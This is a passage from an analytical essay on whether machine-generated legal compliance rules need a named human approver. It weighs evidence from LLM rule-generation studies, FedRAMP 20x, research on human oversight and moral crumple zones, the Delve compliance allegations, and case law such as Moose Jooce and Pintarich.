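To test the judge, Sedigin and colleagues had expert annotators label 300 rules without seeing its decisions. The judge's precision was 0.941, so the experts agreed with about 94% of its approvals. Its recall was 0.974, so it approved about 97% of the rules the experts found acceptable. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.813.

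These are good results, but they look better than they otherwise would because most of the rules were fine to begin with. The published figures imply that the judge approved about 237 of the 300 rules, and that the experts objected to about 14 of those. The experts objected to about 70 rules in total, so the judge let through roughly one in five of the rules it should have stopped.

If the same precision held for the 2,698 rules that SAGE approved after it had removed duplicates, the number of faulty rules among them would be:

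```
2,698 × (1 − 0.941) ≈ 159
```

Nobody would see these 159 rules before they went live. The calculation assumes that the experts were right, precision measures approvals, removing duplicates didn't change the error rate, and the 300 rules were typical of the rest. The last assumption is doubtful, because the judge approved about 79% of the sample but only 71% of the whole set, and Sedigin and colleagues don't explain how they chose the sample. Even if they chose it at random, with a sample of this size the number of faulty rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 95 to 260. A faulty rule here is any rule the experts objected to, from one with a vague sentence to one with an instruction that would ruin a project.

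The study doesn't measure how many bad rules a person would have let through. If a tired reviewer with 3,779 rules to read misses one bad rule in three, the judge does better on its own. The 159 rules are a reason to keep checking after approval, but they don't by themselves justify preferring human approval. If a person read 300 randomly chosen approved rules, about 18 should be faulty, and the ones the reviewer caught might have something in common. If most of them involved deadlines, the company could send every deadline rule to a person from then on.

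The same precision may not hold for law. Sedigin and colleagues tested guidelines for annotation work and left legal, clinical and regulatory documents to future research. A client can clarify an unclear guideline the same day, but a legislature can't clarify a statute that quickly. The consequences of errors also differ, since a bad annotation rule produces mislabelled images, while a bad SB 53 rule can make a company miss every deadline the rule calculates.

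None of the judge's five scores directly measures whether a rule means the same as its source. The SAGE paper assesses that separately, using software to calculate how similar each rule is to sentences in the document. By this measure, the document supported 84.8% of the rules, 3.2% had no basis in it, and the other 12% fell in between. But a rule that starts the 15 days at the first alert and one that starts them at confirmation would both closely resemble the sentence in SB 53. Either could also be clear, well organised and rated at the right severity. SAGE would send the rule to a person if the model marked the starting point as an inference, but could well approve it if the model treated the starting point as part of the text.

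Automated approval also leaves people to decide where to set the threshold, which is easy to overlook. Whoever decided that a lowest score of 4 was good enough approved 2,698 rules at once. Sedigin and colleagues chose their thresholds using the whole set of documents, so they had none left to test the choice on. A company using such a system for legal rules could ask a named person to sign for the threshold, with the error rate from the latest spot check attached. That person would be accountable for a number they could understand, but not for any particular rule.

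### When the judge learns from careless reviewers

When a reviewer approves a rule without editing it, SAGE records the approval as calibration data for the judge. If people keep approving a certain kind of rule unchanged, the judge was probably too strict about it and should pass similar rules in future, so that people have less to review over time.

A rubber-stamping reviewer also approves rules without editing them. Suppose someone approves 50 rules without reading them, and ten are bad. The judge now has ten bad rules labelled as good. It becomes more likely to approve similar rules, which then never reach a person. The review queue also gets shorter, which the company may take as a sign that the system is improving.

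The people who handle exceptions are meant to catch the judge's mistakes. If their approvals also train the judge, one careless reviewer can weaken both the human review and the judge. Sedigin and colleagues don't test for this, and the effect could be small if the system gives each approval little weight. They say the judge's scores are not very stable in the early rounds, before it has collected many approvals.

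A company could calibrate the judge only on labels from experts who haven't seen its scores, as in the 300-rule test. It could also mix rules with known answers into the review queue and ignore approvals from anyone who gets too many of those rules wrong. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used a version of this in *Executable Governance for AI* when they built a set of human-written rules for comparison. Five per cent of their annotators' assignments were hidden items that a senior reviewer had already settled.

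### Two systems tested on real law

Datla and colleagues needed those human-written rules to test Policy-to-Tests, a system that turns policy documents into machine-readable rules. They applied it to parts of the EU AI Act, HIPAA's privacy rule, NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk and a Microsoft standard. As in SAGE, code checks the format of each rule and a language model looks for problems, such as an exception that conflicts with the requirement. A language model then repairs the rule with as few edits as possible. Policy-to-Tests can also run a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, to find rules that require and forbid the same thing.

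The system produced rules for 76% of the HIPAA passages in which the annotators had found a rule, but for only 55% of those in the EU AI Act. Any method of approval that reviews only the system's output will overlook the missing rules, whether a judge scores that output or a lawyer reads it, so someone has to compare the finished set with the statute.

The content of the rules matched the human versions less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity across the fields ranged from 0.24 for the EU AI Act to 0.30 for the Microsoft standard. With GPT-5 mini, the judge and repair steps raised coverage from 93% to 94% in a separate comparison. With the older GPT-4o mini, they lowered coverage from 89% to 80% and made the requirements in the rules less like the human ones. Both are small models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

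Some of the mismatch may come from disagreement among the human annotators. Their agreement on which hazard a rule addressed had a kappa of 0.64, well below the agreement between SAGE's judge and its experts, although the tasks were different. If two careful people write different rules from the same passage, a model that disagrees with the final version is not necessarily wrong.

Even imperfect rules can be useful. Datla and colleagues used three of the HIPAA rules to block an assistant's improper answers. Across 60 prompts, two-thirds of which were written to disguise or complicate the request, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%. A language model decided what counted as a violation, so the result shows that the rules changed the assistant's behaviour in the intended direction, but not that a court would agree with them.

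The system is also cheap and fast. Processing all four documents cost about $20 and took at most three hours per document, while Datla and colleagues estimate that experienced annotators would need 32 to 51 hours in total. A company could have new draft rules within hours of a legislature amending a statute. Datla and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human oversight remains essential where the stakes are high. Their system sometimes drops qualifiers or blurs the difference between "may", "should" and "shall", which can determine whether a statute imposes a duty.

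In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test by running the rules on cases with known answers. In their system, one language model writes code for each provision of a law. The code determines whether the provision applies, whether the organisation complied with it, and how it affects other provisions. Another model scores the code from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the logic is complete and whether each condition has a yes-or-no answer. The first model rewrites the code in response, for up to ten rounds, and the system keeps the highest-scoring version without human approval.

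The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.7 out of 100 on cases under the EU AI Act, 61.2 under the GDPR and 55.3 under Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. It outscored every method Kim and colleagues compared it with on all three sets. But its lowest score was on the most realistic set, the Korean cases, which came from 406 published decisions by the country's privacy regulator. The other two sets included invented scenarios. The system found 80% of the violations in the Korean cases, but its F1 score of 55.3 implies that more than half of the violations it reported were false alarms.

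One of those cases closely resembles the SB 53 problem. An organisation told people about a data breach soon after it received the results of its investigation. The law required it to tell them "without delay", and that duty had begun four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach. GPT-5 missed the violation when it reasoned about the case directly, but Code-as-Auditor found it. The case had a correct answer because the Korean regulator had already decided when the duty began, but there is no such answer yet for "discovering" in SB 53.

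A company could try to detect such unsettled questions by having several models write the rule independently and running every version on the same events. If one version gives a deadline of 16 March and another gives 27 March, the rule should go to a person. But if every model happens to choose the first alert, the versions will agree even though the law leaves the question open.

Kim and colleagues also found that more checking could make the rules worse. When they increased the maximum number of rounds from 10 to 14, F1 fell by 12.7 points on the GDPR and by 16.3 on the Korean law. Because the system keeps the highest-scoring version, the extra rounds should not have lowered the verifier's scores, even though the rules became less accurate. They acknowledge that their loop confirms only that the code is a well-formed procedure, not that it keeps the statute's meaning. Without the loop,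 however, the code didn't run at all.

Code-as-Auditor also offers a useful way to decide what to escalate. The answer to each question about a case can be true, false or unknown, and the unknowns form a list of facts that somebody still needs to find. By default, the system assumes there is no violation unless the record proves one. That makes sense for judging a finished legal case, but in a live compliance system it would produce the error that Marino and Lane most want to avoid, so a company should send the unknowns to a person.

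### Results from companies

Reports from working businesses are more favourable but less detailed. Paul and Nandy turned the EU AI Act's technical requirements into 43 automated checks and applied them to a high-risk advisory chatbot and a content generator. The checks found all 12 problems that a manual audit had found, and cut audit work from 72 hours to 18. Their slides omit the number of false alarms. Paul and Nandy also list 2 August 2026 as the start of the Act's high-risk duties. The EU has since postponed that date, so a rule containing it would already need replacing.

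Many of the checks depend on numbers that the Act doesn't contain. Paul and Nandy point out that someone has to turn a phrase like "appropriate levels" into an explicit threshold before software can test it. They want companies to record each number and its source so others can challenge it. Their proposal makes the legal choice visible but doesn't require a lawyer to approve it.

At the software company Intuit, automated rules control who may use which data and for what purposes. Sondag, a lawyer who leads data governance there, reports in *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, that this "accelerated the review time for low-risk cases by 80%". The piece gives no method or starting figure. The 80% is also ambiguous, because a five-day review would now take one day if review time fell by 80%, but nearly three days if review speed rose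 by 80%.

More importantly, Intuit saves time by automating individual cases. Staff define a data rule once, and software applies it to each request without a person reviewing every decision. Intuit would still save that time if a named approver signed every rule, so the example alone is not enough to justify activating rules without approval.

### FedRAMP 20x

The US government has adopted automated checking on a larger scale while keeping the final signature. The FedRAMP programme assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Its older process relies on annual assessments and documents that often exceed 800 pages. In March 2025 it launched FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of this paperwork with evidence that software can collect and check.

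Cloud service providers report on Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes such as restricting network traffic or logging changes. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* asks them to collect evidence continuously and detect when a system drifts from its intended settings. It usually sets no specific numbers. In the pilot's second phase, providers had to automate the validation of at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The older process remains available until 11 June 2027, FedScoop reported.

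FedRAMP also publishes its rules in a machine-readable format, as it announced in *Propelling Change* (2026). This removes some of the work that SAGE and Policy-to-Tests do, since companies no longer have to extract their duties from a long document. If legislatures also published machine-readable rules, and stated when each deadline starts to run, programmers would have fewer legal choices to make by accident.

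People still make several of the important decisions. For the class of service formerly called "Moderate", FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The assessor has to establish that the provider's security measures exist and work. If a provider says that its firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor looks at the firewall's settings and then at evidence that it is blocking the traffic. Automation lets many providers check most of their measures continuously instead of relying on samples. But FedRAMP tells assessors that some findings "require technical judgment", and that they should talk to the provider's engineers and then test what the engineers tell them.

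The provider remains accountable for everything it submits, including information from outside tools. FedRAMP (2026) also requires providers to submit their own applications. Assessors could previously apply for them, which caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents. A company that lets a language model write its compliance rules could easily create the same confusion.

Finally, a certified service still needs approval from each agency that wants to use it. FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies to complete their own Authorization to Operate, the decision that NIST's guidance assigns to an authorising official. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP now calls its own decision a "certification" so that people don't confuse the two. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2026) told its staff in July that a cloud service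 must meet the department's own authorisation requirements before going into operation, even if it has FedRAMP certification.

FedRAMP 20x therefore supports automated checking much more than automated approval. It also deals with questions that are unusually easy to check by machine, such as whether a firewall blocks traffic.

Under this division of labour, an authorising official who receives a certified package full of passing checks has little reason to look further and needs special permission to demand more evidence. Agencies may not ask a certified provider for more information than FedRAMP requires unless the head of the agency or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. They may ask for clarification, and FedRAMP advises them to have a senior security official read the provider's regular reports.

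## The case that sign-off creates false assurance

An agency official who signs off on a certified cloud service without looking beyond the certification adds no scrutiny. Sceptics of sign-off think this usually happens when an organisation puts a person at the end of an automated process. They also think it can be worse than having no sign-off, because colleagues, customers and regulators may check less carefully once they know that someone has signed.

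The sceptics make two claims about sign-off, which need different evidence. The first is that the reviewer doesn't improve the result, so just as many bad rules take effect as would without her. The second is that her presence shifts blame away from those who designed or bought the system. A reviewer who caught half the bad rules would refute the first claim, but she could still be blamed for one that nobody in her position could have caught.

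### Oversight that doesn't improve the result

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

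Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to evade, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion may not help. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which raised detention rates. Policies on meaningful oversight often call for explanations of how the algorithm works, but explanations can make people trust its wrong answers more.

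Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. A government adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks those staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

This evidence comes from individual cases, and Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision. Someone approving a rule usually has more time. She may also face a question with no settled answer, such as what "discovering" should mean in SB 53, and software can't be more accurate than she is on such a question. Green's argument applies better to the parts of the approver's job that have right answers, such as checking that the code includes every exception. Even on individual cases, the evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many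 of an algorithm's errors.

Oversight can also make results worse by persuading people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 rules and 50 are bad. Without a reviewer, the company would keep improving the model until only ten were bad. With a reviewer, it uses the model as it is, and she catches half the bad rules, so 25 take effect instead of ten.

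Green sees a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and in that case the court needed evidence that judges would notice when the score was wrong.

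Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call the mistake behind such policies the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker notices that people are flexible and machines are fast, and expects a combination of the two to have both advantages, but it may have neither. If a company sends one lawyer 100 machine-written rules a day, the rules wait in her queue and she has no time to think about them, so the company gets neither the speed of automation nor her judgement. Crootof and colleagues criticise lawmakers for adding people without considering how they will work with the machines. They take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should make a given decision.

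### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline had attributed the accident primarily to human error. Yet the clogged pipe that started it had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

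Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they weren't the ones who decided that the department would use the system. Similarly, Crootof and colleagues recount that Boeing at first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight controls, which Boeing had misled the regulator about.

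Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish also studied public perceptions of blame, which can differ from legal liability.

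Maria Ortega, the fictional general counsel in the SB 53 example, is better placed than a reactor operator in an emergency because she has time, can ask for information and can refuse to sign. If she misreads the statute, it's fair to blame her. But if an engineer raises the alert threshold without telling her and the company misses a deadline, her signature may be the first thing an investigator finds. A specific attestation would help her show that someone else chose the threshold. A junior compliance officer with no real power to refuse would be worse off.

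### What "a human approves every rule" leaves out

A company could truthfully make this promise about all the approvals described so far, including the careless ones. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, explains why by separating three things that people call a control. The *stated control* is the promise in a policy or contract, the *operating control* is the mechanism that carries out that promise, and the *evidence of operation* is the record that the mechanism worked. Auditors have long made similar distinctions.

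| | For "a human approves every rule" | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Stated control | The sentence in the company's policy | The policy doesn't count a new alert threshold as a rule |
| Operating control | Software that loads only signed rules, and an approver with the statute, the test results, enough time and the power to refuse | The approver has 200 rules to clear by Friday |
| Evidence of operation | Records of what the approver read, asked, corrected and refused | The log contains only a name and a time |

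The company can often test the operating control with arithmetic. At five minutes a rule, one person would need about 315 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, to read the 3,779 rules that SAGE kept. If the log shows that she approved them all in an afternoon, the stated control was still met, but she can't have examined the rules.

When the timing looks plausible, the evidence is harder to interpret. An approver who never refuses a rule may be careless, or the engineers may fix every problem before she sees it. Some European guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green warns against simply encouraging people to disagree, because people often override algorithms when they shouldn't. A refusal target would have the same weakness, because an approver could meet it by rejecting good rules.

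### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of producing evidence of examinations that had never taken place. Delve helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent them to firms that signed without checking. Delve also allegedly gave customers minutes of board meetings that never happened, and web pages that advertised security measures before the customers had done any work.

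The accusations rest partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. DeepDelver analyzed 494 SOC 2 reports, according to *The Delve Scandal* by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor. All but one were nearly identical, down to the same typing error, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.

Delve disputes the allegations, which its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Templates could explain identical wording, and even a repeated typing error, but not the more serious allegation that test results and conclusions were written before an auditor had seen any evidence. The audit firms' working papers would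 be better evidence on that point than the reports.

Inc. reported that several customers have announced they are moving to Delve's competitors. According to WeMoral, the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, had cut ties with it by August 2026, and a class action had followed. Neither development proves the allegations, since an investor may leave to protect its reputation and a lawsuit begins before a court has weighed the evidence.

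DeepDelver also admits that the writer's own employer adopted Delve's ready-made policies knowing they were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. The admission is more believable because it is embarrassing. Other businesses may then have relied on the resulting documents. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certifications are flawed, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on them.

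Even if every allegation is true, the case doesn't favour automated checks over signatures. Someone willing to invent board minutes could also invent test results. DeepDelver claims that most of Delve's supposed connections to customers' systems were just places to upload screenshots.

### The US government drops a mandatory attestation

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has also stopped trusting one kind of signed statement. Its 2022 policy required agencies to obtain statements from software producers confirming that the producers followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

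OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. It complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). It also objected that the policy ignored insecure hardware and distracted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. Agencies may now set their own requirements, and they can still ask for the old form.

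Lipner, the executive director of the software security group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered too few of the practices NIST recommends. Morrison Foerster predicted in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) that replacing one standard process with ad hoc requests would create more uncertainty for companies selling to the government.

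If Lipner is right, the form made little difference to the best producers, and its value depended on whether weaker ones improved their security, admitted that they fell short, or signed anyway. OMB may be right that the policy was unproven, but that doesn't mean it failed. Finding out would require comparing the security of similar software from producers who had to sign and producers who didn't, but the standard form was mandatory for less than two years.

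### Proof before deployment

Green wants an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and that any human oversight it proposes works, before it uses either. He doesn't want governments simply to remove the person and let the algorithm decide alone. He would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or entirely to people, and let a trustworthy algorithm make most or all of those that need little. An agency that wants to combine the two should run experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will do the job, and keep monitoring the results after deployment.

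The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. He wants the process to make agency leaders answer for adopting the algorithm, so they can't easily blame the staff who operate it.

A company could adapt the experimental part for rules like SB 53's. It might give several lawyers 40 machine-written rules, ten of which contain known mistakes, and compare what they catch with what an automated judge catches alone. If the lawyers add nothing, the company shouldn't tell its board that their approval makes the rules more accurate.

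Green's proposal still requires approval before activation, but it changes who gives that approval and what evidence they need. This puts him closer to supporters of a named approver than his criticism of human oversight suggests.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, and to be clear about the person's role, which might be to correct errors, justify a decision, protect someone's dignity, be accountable or slow the process down. A lawyer who signs to record how the company interprets "discovering" needs legal authority and a clear account of the options, while someone who signs to confirm that the code works needs technical skill and test results. If a company asks one person to do both jobs, only one may get done.

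Some executives would have people do less approving of individual decisions. In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, Shadman Zafar, who runs a credit investment firm, calls the human in the loop "the French fries of AI governance" and suggests that people design and verify the limits within which software works. For the SB 53 tracker, a person might set a limit such as "never calculate a deadline later than 15 days after the first alert". That would stop some errors in every rule the software wrote, but the limit depends on how someone interprets "discovering".

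Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a forum hosted by the European Commission, calls the current practice "human-as-shield". It also warns that a language model checking another model may share its weaknesses, especially if both come from the same developer. This worry is reasonable for the automated judges in systems like SAGE. The piece is less convincing when it treats one law firm's filing of invented citations as conclusive proof that human review can't work, since a single failure is weak evidence of how often review succeeds.

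### Repairing the control

Defenders of sign-off can accept most of these criticisms and still support requiring it. The company can give an approver fewer rules to review if she has no time, and the power to keep a rule switched off if she can't refuse. Companies can use Mondaq's list of what makes a control work (trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback) to identify what to repair.

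Green himself thinks some improvement is likely. One promising method is to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Ortega could write down when she thinks the 15 days should start before opening the model's draft. If the draft gives a different start date, she would know exactly what to investigate. But Green doubts that training and better design can solve the problem completely, because automation bias persists even in people trained to resist it.

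Fixing the review won't necessarily make the blame fairer. To assign blame more fairly, the company would have to match each signature to what the signer controls. An engineer could sign for the systems the alerts cover, Ortega for the reading of the statute, and an executive for the decision to run the tracker with its known gaps. Green's objection would still apply if the system should not exist at all, because better oversight would make the system easier to defend.

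Defenders of sign-off can also excuse every failure as poor implementation, in which case no evidence could count against the practice. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance what result would change its mind. For example, it might decide to stop counting approval as a check on accuracy if approvers still miss most of the mistakes planted as a test after it has cut their workload and improved their information. It could still keep the signature as a record of who chose the company's reading of the law, since that use doesn't depend on the signer's ability to find mistakes in code.

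## Does a rule need a human decision to be legally valid?

A company that finds its approvers catch few mistakes might stop asking for their signatures. Whether that is legal depends on what the rule does. A government agency may issue a rule that binds the public, such as a restriction on selling a product. An agency or a business may let software make a decision about one person, such as refusing a loan. A company may also run its own rule, like the SB 53 deadline, to help it meet a duty that a legislature has imposed. Different law applies to each situation, so a court ruling about a regulation is a poor guide to what a company may do with its incident tracker.

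### A company rule that nobody signed

The company's own rule is the simplest case. The developer's reporting duty under SB 53 exists before anyone codes the rule, and continues even if the code is wrong, unsigned or switched off.

Suppose the tracker starts using the 15-day rule without Maria Ortega's approval and files a report on time. The report counts, because the statute requires the developer to report but doesn't require anyone to approve the software. If the tracker misses the deadline, the developer has broken the law, and the lack of a signature is no defense. Ortega's signature wouldn't excuse the breach either, though it might help persuade a court that the company took the duty seriously.

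The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes the same view of AI agents. Its *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that companies may try to blame an agent for errors, but that agents are not legal entities and the organisation remains responsible. The ICO repeated the point in October 2026, after questioning OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent incidents. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

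Some laws require a company to sign a document, such as New York's annual cybersecurity certification. A company that omits the signature breaks the filing rule, but its security duties stay the same. A company can also create a sign-off requirement by promising one. If a large developer states in its published SB 53 framework that a named lawyer approves every reporting rule, running a rule without that approval could make the statement false. The tracker would still calculate the same deadline, and the developer would still have to meet it.

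### Late approval of a public rule

A regulation creates duties for people who had no part in writing it, so it matters more whether the person who issued it had the power to do so. In the United States, the Constitution's Appointments Clause controls who can become a federal "officer". The president appoints officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint junior ones.

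*Moose Jooce v. Food & Drug Administration* (Judge Rogers, 2020) concerned a regulation allegedly issued by someone who was not an officer. In May 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) brought e-cigarettes under federal tobacco law. The health secretary held the power to do this and had delegated it to the FDA's commissioner, who had delegated it to Leslie Kux, the associate commissioner for policy. Kux issued the rule. E-cigarette businesses and a nonprofit sued in 2018, arguing that the rule had been void from the start because only a properly appointed officer could issue it.

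In April 2019, while the case was still in court, Commissioner Scott Gottlieb signed a statement ratifying the rule as of the day it was published. He wrote that he based this on "my careful review of the rule" and his close involvement in the policy. The appeals court assumed without deciding that Kux lacked the necessary authority, and held that Gottlieb's ratification had cured the defect.

The challengers objected that Gottlieb had acted too late, but in an earlier case the court had accepted a ratification made during a lawsuit. Their better argument was that an official who ratifies a rule must be able to make the same decision at the time of ratification. By 2019 the FDA had received dozens of comments about the health benefits of vaping, and they said Gottlieb couldn't reasonably adopt the rule without considering them. Rogers replied that the FDA had closed its rulemaking record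 in 2016, so Gottlieb had no duty to look at anything newer. Nothing in the record suggested that he had failed to make "a detached and considered judgment".

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *Jooce v. Food and Drug Administration*, the petitioners had asked whether an official who ratifies a rule must meet the standard of reasoned decision-making that normally governs rulemaking. The Court left the appeals court's decision in place without endorsing it.

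*Moose Jooce* gives some support to requiring a named approver, since the court relied on an identified person with authority who stated in writing that he had reviewed the rule. But he signed the ratification almost three years after the rule was published, so the case doesn't support requiring approval before activation. The court also required very little proof of the review. It took the ratification "at face value" because the challengers had no evidence that he hadn't thought about the rule. An approval given without any real review would probably have passed too, if it came with a well-written statement.

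Kux was a human official who issued the rule after the FDA considered public comments, so the court didn't have to decide whether ratification could validate a regulation that software had written and published by itself.

Under the law of agency, a person can ratify, or adopt, an act that someone else carried out on their behalf without permission. A company could do the same with compliance rules. If the tracker had been running an unsigned rule since March, Ortega could adopt it in June, and everyone would then know who was responsible for it, but any report filed late would still be late.

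### A letter without a decision

Applying a rule to one person raises a different problem, because an official may have the power to decide but never use it. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014, his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, gave Pintarich until 30 January 2015 to pay the tax and intended to consider the interest later.

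Celantano typed some details into a system that held hundreds of template letters. The system produced a letter and sent it out without his reading it. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that it said included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said it had issued the letter in error and would waive only a small part of the interest.

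In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia thought the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two held that nobody had decided to waive the interest, because such a decision requires an official to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly. Celantano, the official who sent the letter, had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that waiving more than $75,000 required a more senior officer.

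Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the court should ask whether the office had acted within its normal practices and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, was working on that request, and deliberately used the system that generated the letter. To Kerr, this was no different from dictating a letter, getting it back with a mistake, and signing it unread. He accepted that authority still mattered, since people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. But he pointed out that agencies already let software make decisions in bulk, and that a legal definition that depended on human thought might soon be out of date.

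Kerr's view seems fairer to the person who receives the letter. The majority's test protected the tax office from the effects of its own software and disadvantaged a man who had done what the letter asked. If courts applied the same test to other automated decisions, an agency could disown an inconvenient result by showing that none of its staff had thought about it. The majority acknowledged the apparent unfairness but considered the facts unusual and unlikely to recur often, which Kerr doubted.

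The ruling has limits. Pintarich's lawyers did not raise contract law, or argue that the office had to honour a promise he had relied on, until the appeal. The court refused to consider either argument because the office would have needed to bring different evidence at the trial. Parliament can also provide that a computer's output counts as an agency's decision, as it has for the registration of business names.

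*Pintarich* also separates signatures from decisions. The letter had a deputy commissioner's name at the bottom but no signature, and the trial judge held that the missing signature made no difference under the tax regulations. The problem was that no one at the office had reached a conclusion about the interest. The case leaves open whether a person who thinks a rule through and approves it in advance has reached a conclusion about everyone it later covers. That person has considered the type of case, which Celantano did not do for the interest, but does not know about the particular taxpayer.

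### Germany's permission to automate

German law partly answers this question. As Ludwigs and Velling explain, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue a *Verwaltungsakt* fully automatically since 1 January 2017. A *Verwaltungsakt* is an official decision that binds someone in a particular case, such as a building permit or a demand for a fee.

The section, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, requires that a legal provision permit the automation and that the authority have neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion when it may choose between several lawful outcomes. It has a margin of assessment when the law leaves it the final judgement on whether the facts meet a standard, as when it marks some state examinations. A vague word in a statute doesn't by itself create a margin of assessment, because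 German courts usually decide what such words mean.

Pintarich's request would have failed this test because the Australian statute let the tax office waive interest where it considered doing so "fair and reasonable". A fee based only on a building's size might pass.

Guckelberger (2024) notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that German tax and social security law have their own provisions, which permit full automation unless something about the individual case calls for an official to handle it. This resembles automated approval with exceptions, but it covers decisions about people rather than the rules behind them. She adds that most German states have adopted section 35a for their own authorities. An amending law printed by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, combines the section with a duty to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the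 automated process would miss.

Under section 35a, the essential human choice is the lawmaker's choice to permit automation for a particular kind of decision. The section doesn't require an official to sign the code that implements the law.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR also focuses on the person affected. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

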